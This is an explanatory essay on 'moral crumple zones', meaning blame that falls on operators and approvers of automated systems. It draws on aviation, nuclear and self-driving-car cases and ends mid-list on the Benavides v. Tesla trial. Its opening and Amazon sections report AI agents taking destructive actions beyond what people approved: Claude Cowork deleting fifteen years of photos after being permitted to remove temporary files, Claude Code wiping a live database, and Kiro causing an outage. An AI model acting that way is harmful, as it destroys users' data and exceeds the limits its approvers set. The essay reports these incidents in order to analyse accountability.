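# Moral crumple zones: who is blamed when a person approved what an automated system did

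## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist then at the research institute Data & Society, introduced the term in the 2010s, with aircraft pilots as her leading example. AI agents may be putting many more people in that position. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Many agents show an approval prompt before certain actions and wait for a person, the approver, to confirm them. How often prompts appear depends partly on the user's settings. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can choose which actions need their permission, and that some let it do more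 without asking to save time.

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that reads and edits files on a user's computer, to tidy his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov gave it. The agent then deleted a folder of photos his wife had taken over 15 years. In a message quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent told him that while reorganising the photos, its script had run a delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. The command bypassed the trash, and the computer had no local backup. Apple support pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, which let him recover the photos.

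Davidov had approved the deletion of some temporary files, but the agent deleted photographs. Landymore's headline still called him the "Blundering Husband". In NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Davidov warned about the product, which he called "not ready to go mainstream". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Anthropic as the developer (the company that builds the system) and Davidov as the deployer (the party that puts it to use and sets its permissions). It also lists him among the people harmed. Deployers are usually organisations, but someone who runs an agent at home is both deployer and approver.

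### Elish's definition

The term grew out of historical work by Elish and Hwang (2015), whose *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* studied how law and society had responded to autopilot and cruise control. It found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more human tasks. Autopilot lawsuits, for example, still focused on the pilot as software did more of the flying. Elish wrote in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016) that control and responsibility had become "misaligned". Elish (2019) gave the full definition in an academic article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, using the term for cases in which people misattribute responsibility for an action to someone "who had limited control over the behavior" of an automated system.

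The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the front of a modern car, which folds up in a crash and absorbs the force so that less of it reaches the people inside. The operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal consequences when the system as a whole fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects people, the operator protects the technology, which still looks faultless.

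Calling someone a moral crumple zone means claiming that they had little control and that others blamed them more than so little control would justify. This is a judgment about whether the blame was fair, so both claims need evidence. A mocking headline about Davidov is evidence that he was blamed, but not of how much control his click gave him.

### Three Mile Island and Therac-25

Elish's main example outside transport is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it.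 The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water poured out through it as steam, while instruments in the control room showed the valve as closed.

The operators also had no direct reading of how much water covered the core. In normal running the reactor vessel was always full, so the plant had no instrument for it. The staff went by the water level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the pressure, and that level was high. Worried that the tank would fill up completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They had also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated, and over a third of it melted. (Elish places the missing gauge on the steam generator. The NRC's account is the more exact.)

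Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story opened with the claim that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one and, as Elish points out, mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end. *Time* also ran a piece titled *Human error is to blame*.

The official inquiry is a less clear case than Elish suggests. She quotes *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, as saying that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The commissioners did write that, and they named inappropriate actions by operators and their supervisors as the major cause. But they had just explained that "people-related" problems meant more than the shortcomings of individuals, and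 in their next sentence they also faulted the management and the regulator. Other investigations had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The commissioners agreed that the accident would have stayed small if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but objected that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes".

They had good reason to object. Training had not prepared even the senior operators for anything so confusing, and the written procedures could be read as telling them to do what they did. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had noticed that operators in a similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. The engineer urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it did not. Elish acknowledges that the commission saw systemic problems. The blame that best fits her concept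 came from the headlines and those other investigations.

The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows that an operator's mistake is not enough to create a moral crumple zone. If a technician quickly typed a particular wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation while displaying an error that suggested it had delivered none. The technician would then give the dose again. All six known accidents involved massive overdoses. Although the technicians had mistyped and repeated the dose, the blame fell on the software. Numerous lawsuits against the manufacturer followed, and a 1986 *New York Times* headline attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake".

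Elish thinks publicity also matters, because moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a sudden and widely reported accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already put the fault with the manufacturer. What the operator could see matters too. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients who complained of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong, which makes it easy to ask why they did not fix it, although they had neither the information nor the authority they needed. Finally, the Therac-25 did not work as designed, whereas at Three Mile Island, on Elish's reading, the system worked as designed and the design was bad. This last contrast is the weakest part of the comparison, because a valve at Three Mile Island jammed open, which it was not designed to do.

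Elish drew these features from a handful of accidents she chose herself, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, so they are hypotheses more than findings. They fit approval prompts fairly well. The approver learns from the prompt that something is about to happen and has a moment to refuse it. If the approver says yes and harm follows, the developer can argue that the software worked as designed. Elish noticed an early version of this in Tesla's 2015 proposal that the driver "sign off" on an automated lane change by using the turn signal.

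### Why it is more than scapegoating

Unlike a scapegoat, which someone has to pick, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because the way the system is set up directs blame towards the nearest operator. Formal rules may give the operator final authority, while the tests for a malfunction cover only the machine. Once the machine has passed those tests, the human is the only part left that could have failed, and people pay less attention to the designers and managers who decided what the operator could see and do.

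Amazon's explanation of an outage in December 2025 somewhat fits this pattern. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division let AI coding tools make changes without oversight, and that one of these tools, Kiro, caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. That may well be true, and a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand. But "user error" doesn't describe the organisation's part in the failure well, because an organisation decides what permissions its engineers and their tools have,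 and Amazon reportedly made peer review of such changes mandatory only after the outage.

### Four things called responsibility

Arguments about these cases easily go wrong because "responsible" can mean four different things. One is having caused a harm. Davidov's request, his approval, the agent's script and Anthropic's decision to release an agent that can delete files all helped cause what happened to the photographs. Another is deserving blame, which takes more than causing harm. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause a death and deserve no blame.

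Answerability is a duty to explain what happened, and it need not involve blame or payment. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Accountability Case Study 1* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, cites the anthropologist Webb Keane's view that an accountable machine must be able to respond when someone asks it "why?". Claude Cowork did fairly well by that standard, since it told Davidov which command it had run. But the duty to explain falls on people and companies, even when a machine is able to give the explanation. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it. It can exist without blame, as when an employer has to pay for damage that an employee caused.

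Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person could affect what happened, for instance by refusing or by stopping it. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might come of it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes the lack of control in a moral crumple zone as a lack of discretion. People who carry responsibility in an organisation should have both discretion and a reason to avoid punishment, but people in a moral crumple zone have only a reason to avoid punishment.

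Elish's definition mentions only control, but knowledge matters at least as much in her examples. The operators at Three Mile Island controlled the pumps and could have left the water running, but they didn't have an accurate picture of the reactor. An approver can easily be in the same position, fully able to refuse but with little idea of what approving will do.

The programmer Alexey Grigorev described such a case in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Grigorev was using Claude Code to clean up some cloud resources with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes such resources and keeps a file recording which ones exist. He had switched the permission checks off, but the agent still suggested in conversation that it delete everything on record with one command, and he agreed. He had not noticed that the agent had just unpacked a different record into the working folder, one that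 listed his live website. The command deleted the site's database, and the automatic backups went with it. (Amazon, which hosted the site, had kept a hidden copy and restored it.)

Grigorev had control, since he could have refused. He lacked a crucial piece of knowledge, but he says he could have checked. He does not think Claude is to blame. Philosophers disagree about how far ignorance excuses a person who could have found out. Davidov's case is easier on this point, because even a careful reading of a prompt about temporary Office files would not have warned him about the photographs.

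### What Elish does not claim

Elish examines how the public perceives blame, particularly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She suspects that these perceptions influence formal judgments through press coverage and accident reports, and that people who believe they were at fault may never use their legal rights. She does not test either possibility.

She accepts that operators made errors, and writes that at Three Mile Island their actions "led to the accident and exacerbated its severity". She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and she thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the way people can. But she objects that "human error" generally means operators' errors and leaves out designers' errors.

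Elish uses the term for cases where a human being is held accountable. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses it differently, for cases where regulators treat an AI agent as something that decides or understands, so that the agent is held accountable and therefore nobody is. MIT Technology Review reported that Elish wants regulators to consider whether a system sets its operators up to fail. For self-driving cars, such as the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, that means asking whether the safety driver was given a reasonable role.

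## Aircraft accidents and the blame placed on pilots

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation, but American law makes the captain responsible for all of it. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (current 14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and gives them the final say over it. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain this in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks. Elish notes that the rule has stayed the same for decades and that courts have consistently upheld the pilot's authority as the deciding factor in liability.

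The rule is sensible because someone on board has to be able to decide quickly. It would matter less if an inquiry could easily find an autopilot at fault, but Elish argues that certification, the process by which a regulator approves a design, makes this hard. On her account, an autopilot counts as working as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failure in how the two interact can only be recorded as the pilot's.

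The Code of Federal Regulations' rule for airliner autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, prohibits an autopilot from creating a hazardous change in the flight path, even when it malfunctions, but "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". An older FAA circular accepted a delay of three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second on a low approach, counted from when the pilot recognises the malfunction. An approval prompt rests on a similar assumption, that the approver will notice a bad action in time to refuse it.

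Elish goes too far when she writes that no certification covers the interaction between pilot and automation. By 1999, the FAA had acknowledged hazardous interactions between pilots and autopilots and had asked a working group to review the rule (Federal Register, 1999). The FAA's later guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), asks manufacturers to identify failures that pilots should try out. These trials are partly meant to check assumptions about how a pilot would recognise and handle the failures, but they cover only the failures that someone thinks to simulate.

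### The last minutes of Flight 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, which investigates air accidents in France, reconstructed the accident from flight recorders that had lain on the seabed for 23 months. The account below follows the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night when the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, less than half as many as his colleague. About eight minutes after the captain left, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected that the measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

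The flight controls also switched from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law. In normal law the computers override any input that would make the aircraft stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Alternate law does not have this protection. The co-pilot said "I have the controls", corrected a roll to the right and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly each time. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings and told him several times to descend. He pushed the nose down a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

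Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came on again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By then the speed displays were recovering, and none had been wrong for much more than a minute.

The captain came back just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was more than 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall was worse than ever. The warning depends on the angle of attack, and the computers reject that reading whenever the measured speed is below 60 knots. So when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings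 became valid and the warning started again, only to stop when he raised it. The BEA found that at least twice he responded to the returning warning by pulling up. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The reversed warning, which Elish emphasizes, probably did not decide the outcome. The BEA thought the warning may have made the captain's job considerably harder, but that by the time he returned it was "doubtless already too late" to regain control.

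### From the BEA report to the headlines

The BEA does not assign blame, but its summary could easily give the impression that it does. The summary describes the accident as six successive events. The first is the disagreement between the measured speeds, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do, such as making the wrong control inputs and never recognising the stall.

It then explains why the crew acted as they did, and most of the factors it gives were outside the crew's control. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable speed readings there. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but this did not appear among the many messages on the cockpit display. No instrument showed the angle of attack directly. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, kept disappearing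 and reappearing, and may have guided the pilot the wrong way.

The BEA also questioned the safety model, which relied on any crew being able to steady the aircraft and then quickly work out which procedure applied. A badly surprised crew could lose both abilities at once. Certification also assumes that crews have had suitable training, but the BEA noted that nobody had defined a way to check whether a training programme is suitable. This gap supports Elish's point about certification better than her own version does, because it is something regulators had left untested.

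Elish found that American news outlets led with the pilots. In the story she quotes, CNN wrote that the pilots "did not know how to react to what was happening", and followed the BEA's wording closely in describing a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". In the next sentence of its report, the BEA said that regulators had rated the loss of speed readings as a "major" failure, a middle category, and that the assumptions about crew behaviour behind that rating had not held up. CNN left the problems with the probes to the second half of its story.

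Journalists could have reported that the probes were known to ice up and that Airbus and Air France had decided to replace them. The first aircraft received its new probes on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. The European regulator, EASA, had studied earlier incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory. Journalists who read the BEA's six events had grounds to write about the pilots, but their coverage was biased because it stopped at what the crew did and left out most of the explanation.

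### The French courts

According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the Paris Court of Appeal, investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France on 29 August 2019. In May 2021 a chamber of the appeal court sent both companies to trial, and on 17 April 2023 the trial court acquitted them. Prosecutors appealed ten days later, although they had earlier asked for the charges to be dropped, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined them €225,000 each, the maximum.

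The 2023 court had not thought the companies blameless. As Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reported, it found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. The dispute on appeal was therefore largely about causation. In its own summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* ("the faults found"), the appeal court set out four faults by Airbus and two by Air France:

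- Airbus did not make the cockpit display show a general message explaining the source of the failure within its first seconds. The court thought that such a message would have helped the crew to react properly, had Airbus added it after the first incidents involving three probes.
- Airbus did not introduce its stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court held that the procedure would have let the crew react properly, and noted that experts thought the aircraft could still be saved at 35,000 feet. (That was roughly its altitude when the captain returned, when the BEA thought it was too late.)
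- Airbus underestimated how serious the failure was and kept it in the "major" category. A rating of "hazardous" would have made it possible to ground the aircraft. The court also held that the lower rating kept EASA from ordering changes to procedures and training.
- Airbus did not properly inform the airlines. It had the means to do so, but its silences and delays held up decisions about training that would have prepared pilots for the risk.
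- Air France did not train its crews for the situation they met on Flight 447, and the training it did give was unsuitable.
- Air France did not learn enough from its own crews, who had reported repeated icing of the probes in 2008 and 2009. It handled their safety reports badly and did not pass on the information that pilots needed.

The court described all six as negligence that had contributed, indirectly but certainly, to the situation in which 228 people died. Airbus had argued that the pilots' mistakes were the only cause of the accident and so broke the causal chain between the company's conduct and the deaths. The court replied that the faults it had found were enough to rule out this argument, and that the evidence did not support it either. AFP quoted the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions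 occurred". On this reasoning, a pilot's error does not break the causal link between a company and a crash if the company's own negligence helped to produce the situation in which the pilot erred.

Airbus (2026) replied that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own earlier submissions. It announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, to have the legal questions reviewed. Air France is also appealing and said its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", as quoted in Claims Journal. The French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the conviction in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). The Court of Cassation does not seem to have ruled yet, so the convictions could still be overturned.

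French courts have convicted companies over both Flight 447 and a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people. In September 2026, the Paris criminal court fined the airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over the Sahel crash, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported. Elish was writing mainly about how Americans perceive blame, and we may not learn much about that from a French criminal verdict.

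### Were the pilots a moral crumple zone?

The blame for the Flight 447 crash at first fell much as Elish would expect. Early coverage focused on the pilots, who had died and could not defend themselves. According to AFP, both companies consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. But nearly 17 years after the crash, and seven years after Elish's article, a court blamed the companies. So a moral crumple zone may be temporary. Blame can shift back to the companies if somebody has the time and legal standing to keep pursuing them, as the victims' families and eventually the prosecutors did. The fines were still very small for companies of this size, and AFP called them symbolic.

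The pilots made serious errors. The BEA found that the engines and control surfaces responded to the crew's inputs. One co-pilot announced that the speed readings were lost, but neither called for the procedure for that failure. Neither mentioned the stall warning while it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The less experienced co-pilot was flying, and his colleague's calls to correct the flight path were vague, though the BEA considered them sufficient for the short term. AFP reported that the appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That is hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings as an account of what caused the crash, but it makes more sense as a judgment about who should be punished. It also leaves out EASA, which was not on trial but had considered ordering new probes and decided against it.

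Other crews had lost their speed readings to ice and landed safely, but this is weaker evidence against the pilots of Flight 447 than it seems. The BEA found that those crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, and that crews tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had been reassured because none of those aircraft strayed far from its path. The safe landings made it easy to miss that the procedure had been failing for some time. The BEA thought other crews might well ignore the first stall warnings, as the crew of Flight 447 did.

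These pilots also may not fit Elish's definition, which requires "limited control". In one sense they had more control than usual, because under alternate law the computer could no longer overrule them, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Elish concedes that they had enough information to react, though she argues that the system had left them poorly placed to act on it. She cites research showing that pilots' awareness tends to fall and their skills decay as automation does more of the work, and the BEA's findings about training are consistent with this. However, the information was worse than she allows, because no message identified the failure and no instrument showed the angle of attack. Her case is strongest if "control" includes having a realistic chance to work out what to do.

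### The Boeing 737 MAX

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, American investigators turned to the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots much sooner. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined how Boeing had won approval for the design and published its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

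The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s that tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors showed too steep an angle of attack. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

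On the Lion Air flight, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors differed by 59 degrees. The recorded data indicate that the crew used the cutout switches, as Boeing's procedure required, to disconnect the electric system that moves the horizontal tail. But the tail was still set to push the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric system seems to have been connected again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

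Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", the same category as the loss of speed readings on the A330. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem easily, act at once and follow a procedure they knew by heart. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that might set MCAS off. On the real flights, the bad sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the speeds and altitudes disagreed. Boeing did check its assumption, but its test pilots had to deal with only one symptom, while the crews had several at once. The weakness in the FAA's approach to checking assumptions about pilots is that the check can be done under easier conditions than crews will meet.

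The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses had not matched Boeing's assumptions. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the FAA had made the same assumptions, in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB also faulted the FAA's guidance for allowing manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts, and it issued seven recommendations. Endsley, a human factors expert, later told a US House committee that the NTSB and an international review had both cited neglect of human factors when examining what contributed to the crashes.

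Based on Elish's features of a moral crumple zone, one would have expected the pilots to be blamed. The crashes were sudden and widely reported, the pilots knew that something was wrong, and MCAS responded to its false input much as Boeing had designed it to. One likely reason the inquiry reached a different conclusion is that there were two crashes. After two crews at different airlines had failed to respond as Boeing assumed they would, it was harder to attribute the problem to one crew's shortcomings.

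On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. The captain switched off the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again. The crew flew the rest of the way by hand and landed safely. If there had been no second crash, their success would have been the obvious argument for blaming the pilots who died in the first.

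## Car crashes and the driver who was only supervising

Boeing assumed that trained pilots would notice a fault and respond at once, and carmakers assume much the same of ordinary drivers. In many cars, software can steer and control the speed, but the person at the wheel has to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. The law generally still treats that person as the driver.

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly. From Level 3 upwards the software does the whole job of driving, at least for a time or in certain places. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is harder to place. The NTSB, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System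 and Pedestrian* (2019), its final report on the crash, described Uber's aim as Level 4, while *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal note, puts the car at Level 3. The label made little difference to the person in the driver's seat, who had to watch the road and be ready to take over, just as at Level 2. (The UK's planned immunity for users of self-driving cars would not cover someone with that job.)

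The hard part is the handover, when an automated system returns control to a person. The crew of Flight 447 had over four minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea, but a driver may have two or three seconds. According to Elish, Google changed the focus of its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this problem. Even a driver with fast reactions must already be watching when the handover comes, and people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails, which the NTSB calls automation complacency.

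### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. She died at the scene. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The car's radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, from about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

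| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Staying still, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
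| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been and treated her as a new object. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

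The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would already have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. When the second ended, the car still could not avoid Herzberg within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

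The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system running. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

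### What Vasquez and Uber did

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use at the wheel.

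Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's status, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said, as reported by Newsday (2023), that she had instead been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. This makes it hard to argue that Vasquez could have done nothing. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but Vasquez only had to be watching the road and start responding within those few seconds.

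Uber had made supervising the car harder than necessary. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to log unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Operators had to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake for up to four and a half hours between compulsory breaks. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, described the crash as "predictable and avoidable".

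Uber also had good reason to know that operators were using their phones. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat. Supervisors seldom checked the footage, usually only after someone reported a problem, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Its self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without any experience in safety management.

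The NTSB does not assign blame, but its formal conclusion, like the BEA's summary of Flight 447, puts the operator first. The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the "probable cause". It then listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, followed by Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Newsday reported that the board had found Vasquez's failure to be the main cause.

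When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. New cameras alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Although Vasquez could have prevented the crash that evening, Uber had several ways to prevent it months earlier.

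### Who faced consequences

Elish recounts that soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver. The local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber before, so the case went to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She cited a thorough review of the evidence but gave no other reasons.

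Polk sent the case back for a decision about Vasquez. She thought the video of the collision was probably misleading, and recommended that an expert analyze what the driver would or should have seen. NTSB investigators, who had visited the site at the same time of night in the days after the crash, found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested, which counted against Vasquez.

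Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame and that, with nobody else in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour.

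Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept. She had enough control to prevent the death, and she knew she was not supposed to use a phone. Her sentence was also fairly light. But she was the only one to face a criminal penalty, for a kind of failure that already appeared in Uber's own disciplinary records. The Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France over negligence that contributed indirectly to a crash. Arizona's criminal law is different, so Polk may have been right that no charge against Uber was possible, but no one can check this from her letter.

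### Tesla's lane-change confirmation

Vasquez did not approve anything before the crash; the car carried on until she intervened. By contrast, Tesla's 2015 proposal for automated lane changes would have required the driver to confirm each one with the turn signal. Elish took the example from a *Wall Street Journal* article whose headline presented it as Tesla's idea about who is responsible when a driverless car crashes. That year Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company's new steering software was "not a case of abdicating responsibility" and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

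This was quite a good approval prompt, and it gave the driver much more information than Davidov's prompt gave him. The driver knows what the car is about to do, can check the mirrors first and can refuse by doing nothing. But using the turn signal does not show that the driver looked. If the car then hits something in the next lane, people can easily point to the signal and say that the driver chose the manoeuvre, even if the driver had come to rely on the car's sensors to check that the lane was clear.

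### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly hurt.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving most of the fault with McGee. The jury put the harm at about $129 million. Under comparative fault, which divides damages according to each party's share of the fault, Tesla's portion was about $43 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone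 to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, lists as follows:

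- Geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road.
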